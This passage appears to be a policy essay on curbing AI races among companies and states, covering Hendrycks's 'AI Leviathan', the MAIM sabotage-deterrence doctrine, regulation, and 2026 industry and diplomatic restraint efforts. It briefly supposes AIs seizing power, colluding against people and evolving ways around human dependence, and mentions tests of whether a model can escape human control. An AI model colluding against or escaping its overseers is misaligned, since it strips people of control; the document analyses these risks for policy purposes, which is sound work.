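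The most unusual proposal is the "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that restrains any member or outsider that tries to seize power. It comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human politics. The strongest male dominates a group of capuchin monkeys, but people have weapons and can form alliances, so they can gang up on a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks hoped that AIs with different goals could do the same, with human help. He wanted developers to build the technical means for it early, unlike internet security, which the internet's designers left until later and people have been patching ever since.

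A Leviathan works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. If one AI controls 40 per cent of the world's computing power, the others can outmatch it with their 60 per cent, but not if AIs with another 12 per cent join it. Its member AIs might also collude against people. Hendrycks suggested making the AIs depend on humans to spread, but expected them to evolve a way round this eventually.

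A government could require companies to sell only AIs that report and resist rogue systems. Rival states would each have to let the other's AIs restrain their own, which would give an enemy a way to disable their weapons. The Leviathan therefore seems much more practical in business than in war.

Hendrycks also wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, by approving new designs before anyone uses them. One difficulty is that AI develops much faster than governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, a tree who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If a regulator needed a year to approve a model and companies had a new one ready every three months, the newest approved model would be about four versions old. That delay might be worth accepting, but an army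 would be reluctant to accept it if its enemy had no such regulator.

### Who would enforce them?

The "AI Race" chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* ends with suggestions that include some of the same remedies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wanted regulators to have enough independent expertise not to rely on the companies they supervise. They wanted companies to disclose and justify the data they train AI on, and people to make the most important decisions, above all any decision to launch nuclear weapons. They also suggested that AI could help to detect cyberattacks, and that countries might one day develop advanced AI in a single public project, as European countries and others study particle physics together at CERN.

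They mostly left open who would enforce these measures. The table gives the likeliest candidates.

| | On a company | On a state |
|---|---|---|
| **Using safety research** | Its government | Its own government |
| **No rights for AIs** | Legislatures and courts | Its own legislature and courts |
| **AI Leviathan** | A government that sets rules for commercial AIs | Nobody, unless rivals let each other's AIs restrain their own |
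| **Safety regulation** | A national regulator | Its own regulator, which can't bind other states |
| **Disclosing training data** | A national regulator | Foreign inspectors, if a treaty lets them in |
| **People making key decisions** | Regulators and courts | Its own leaders and commanders |
| **Better cyberdefence** | Its government, customers and insurers | Nobody needs to, because it protects the state itself |
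| **International agreements** | The governments that sign | The other signatories, through inspections and sanctions |
| **A shared public project** | Governments, by forbidding private rivals | The other members, for as long as it stays |

A government can impose almost everything in the table on its companies. States mostly have to restrain themselves or one another, which sometimes works. Hendrycks pointed to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and credited cooperation with stopping several countries from building nuclear weapons. But human oversight may be harder to verify than a nuclear programme, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium but can't easily tell whether an officer thinks about each target before approving it.

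### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put much less trust in voluntary cooperation between states. They proposed deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an echo of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Its rivals would be in danger either way.
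2. The rivals therefore spy on its AI projects and threaten to wreck any that come too close.
3. They would begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort.
4. Each state expects its own bid for dominance to fail in this way, so none makes one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are realistic for now, because the most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and because most laboratories have lax security.

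The main objection, made by Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a war. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 70 per cent the next, it would be unclear when a rival should attack. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could see one another's progress clearly or be sure that sabotage would work.

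Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can draw a line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a deterrent can work even if its threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

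But automated research inside a company is much harder to notice than a blackout. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, had to rely on judgement to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a more consequential judgement from whatever information it could steal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection.

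The example of the power grid can also be used against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the American threat of nuclear retaliation might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. If that threat protects the grid, it may protect the data centres too, in which case MAIM fails.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that sabotage would be much of a punishment, because a state would lose its AI project whether it obeyed the threat or ignored it and was attacked. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. A state that expects to lose only the project would go ahead unless sabotage had more than a 90 per cent chance of working. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least force the state to spend heavily on protection. If that cost another 20, any chance above 70 per cent would deter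 the state. But the protection would also make sabotage less likely to work.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even successful deterrence would only delay dangerous AI, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja aim only to give states some years to set up inspections. They think wary rivals would accept limits on AI only if they could detect and stop violations. They also think the threat of sabotage would give those rivals a reason to negotiate.

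### Does deterrence treat states as a special case?

Companies can't use this remedy, because wrecking a rival's data centre to slow it down would be a crime and the police would intervene. For companies, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, so that developers pay for the harm their AI does. They also treat the gradual erosion of human control as a separate problem from the race to superintelligence, with different remedies.

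Liability would remove the shared harm that keeps firms racing in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. It would work well for a faulty loan system, but it would do little about a disaster whose damages were many times what the company could pay, and nothing about one that left nobody to sue.

In practice, the 2025 strategy treats military rivalry as needing its own remedy, but it doesn't claim that the pressure itself is different. A court and a hostile intelligence service both discourage a competitor from racing ahead by penalizing it. States need the second, more dangerous method because no court can compel them, so their need for it doesn't show that they face a different pressure.

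The same security measure can have opposite effects for companies and for states. For a company, better protection against hackers is almost entirely good, since it keeps thieves away from the AI. In 2023 Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended better cyberdefence to reduce the dangers of an AI race. MAIM, however, works only while AI projects remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A company that secures its data centre against criminals might lead a foreign government to think that the company's country is preparing to dominate the world.

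Deterrence also does not limit much of the military race. A state could respect every limit on superintelligence and still let existing AI choose its targets without review. *Against racing to AGI* adds that states trying to deter one another would have reason to build AIs that are good at defeating a powerful adversary. Such AIs might be more inclined to seek power, though states would probably train AI to favour their own side in any case.

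### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is close to Hendrycks's view that the same pressure acts on both. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask their companies to slow down at once.

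The companies' leaders went further on 12 September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030. Amodei published a plan for slowing down advanced AI, and the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. Elon Musk of xAI and Google's leadership also supported a slowdown, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting a particular limit.

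CFR's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Investors made it harder for them to slow down, and the share prices of AI companies fell that week. Altman's delay in selling shares to the public may have helped a little, since a company without publicly traded shares has no share price to defend.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the proposals relied on cooperation among the companies and, to some extent, on government regulation. President Trump's opposition was therefore a serious obstacle, since the American government has authority over all four companies. It was clear after the government's intervention in June that it had the power to regulate them but lacked the will.

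Amodei presented Anthropic's November pause as unilateral, which suggests that the September agreement had not become a joint commitment.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another to serious incidents. But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

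The Paris Call joins companies and states in one agreement with the same promises, which might not suit both. The promise of alerts shows why. A company that reports an accident may be embarrassed, but its rivals can check their own systems for the same fault, which makes everyone's customers safer. An army that reported a fault in its weapons would be showing its enemies how to defeat those weapons.

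Who didn't sign also matters more than how many did. Google had supported a slower pace in September, and a company that signs still has to worry about a rival that doesn't. The gap is larger for states, because the United States and China are rivals and neither joined.

#### What two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen late in 2026, but little came of it. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's official account gave the subject one line, stating that AI should be "always under human control". Trump said that both countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Thorbecke calls this "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

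Such statements could still help if they made each country less afraid that the other would race. *Against racing to AGI* gives two countries 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore scores the same whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but scores a point more by racing if its rival races. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is enough to justify racing, although the scores are meant to show that racing no longer has a clear advantage.

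The case for restraint also depends on holding back making a rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of racing if the first country races, but only a 20 per cent chance if it holds back. The first country then expects 2.0 points from racing and 2.4 from holding back. Restraint can only have this effect if the rival sees it and believes in it. Companies can demonstrate restraint by withholding a product, as Anthropic did. A country would probably have to let inspectors in, and they could not verify restraint from one line in an official account of a meeting.

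### Making caution pay

Caution needs no enforcer if it brings an advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that competition in AI is partly a marathon in which competitors try to accumulate benefits, net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful one gains 8 and loses 1. After ten years the careful country is ahead by 70 to 60. Jackson applies the argument to firms as well as nations, so this remedy could work in both settings.

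This remedy works only if the careless competitor suffers the consequences of its own accidents. Caution is also more advantageous in long races than in short ones, as it was in Han and colleagues' model. Preparing for accidents doesn't necessarily prevent them, either. A company with excellent backups might recover quickly from an AI's mistakes and still have nobody checking the AI's decisions.

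Thorbecke describes signs that Chinese companies have begun to compete on safety. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them. But in the weeks before Thorbecke wrote, Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model, including independent assessments of the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid an outside group to test whether its model could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately weakened its newest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

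These are real changes, but customers may have had little to do with them. Thorbecke attributes the pressure to the debate abroad and to Chinese officials, who have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. In September, Beijing also added loss of control to its official framework of AI risks. The companies may therefore be mainly preparing for regulation, in which case the enforcer is a government rather than customers. Evidence that customers were switching from less safe models to safer ones would make the claim about competition more convincing.

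Thorbecke also points out that China's leaders care intensely about control and have little reason to tolerate AI that threatens the Communist Party's power. That motive should apply to weapons at least as strongly as to chatbots. But Tencent can publish an 81-page report on its model to impress customers and officials, while the Chinese army can't publish a similar report on a weapon without helping its enemies. If both became more careful, foreign rivals would see the change only in the company and would have as much reason as before to fear the army.
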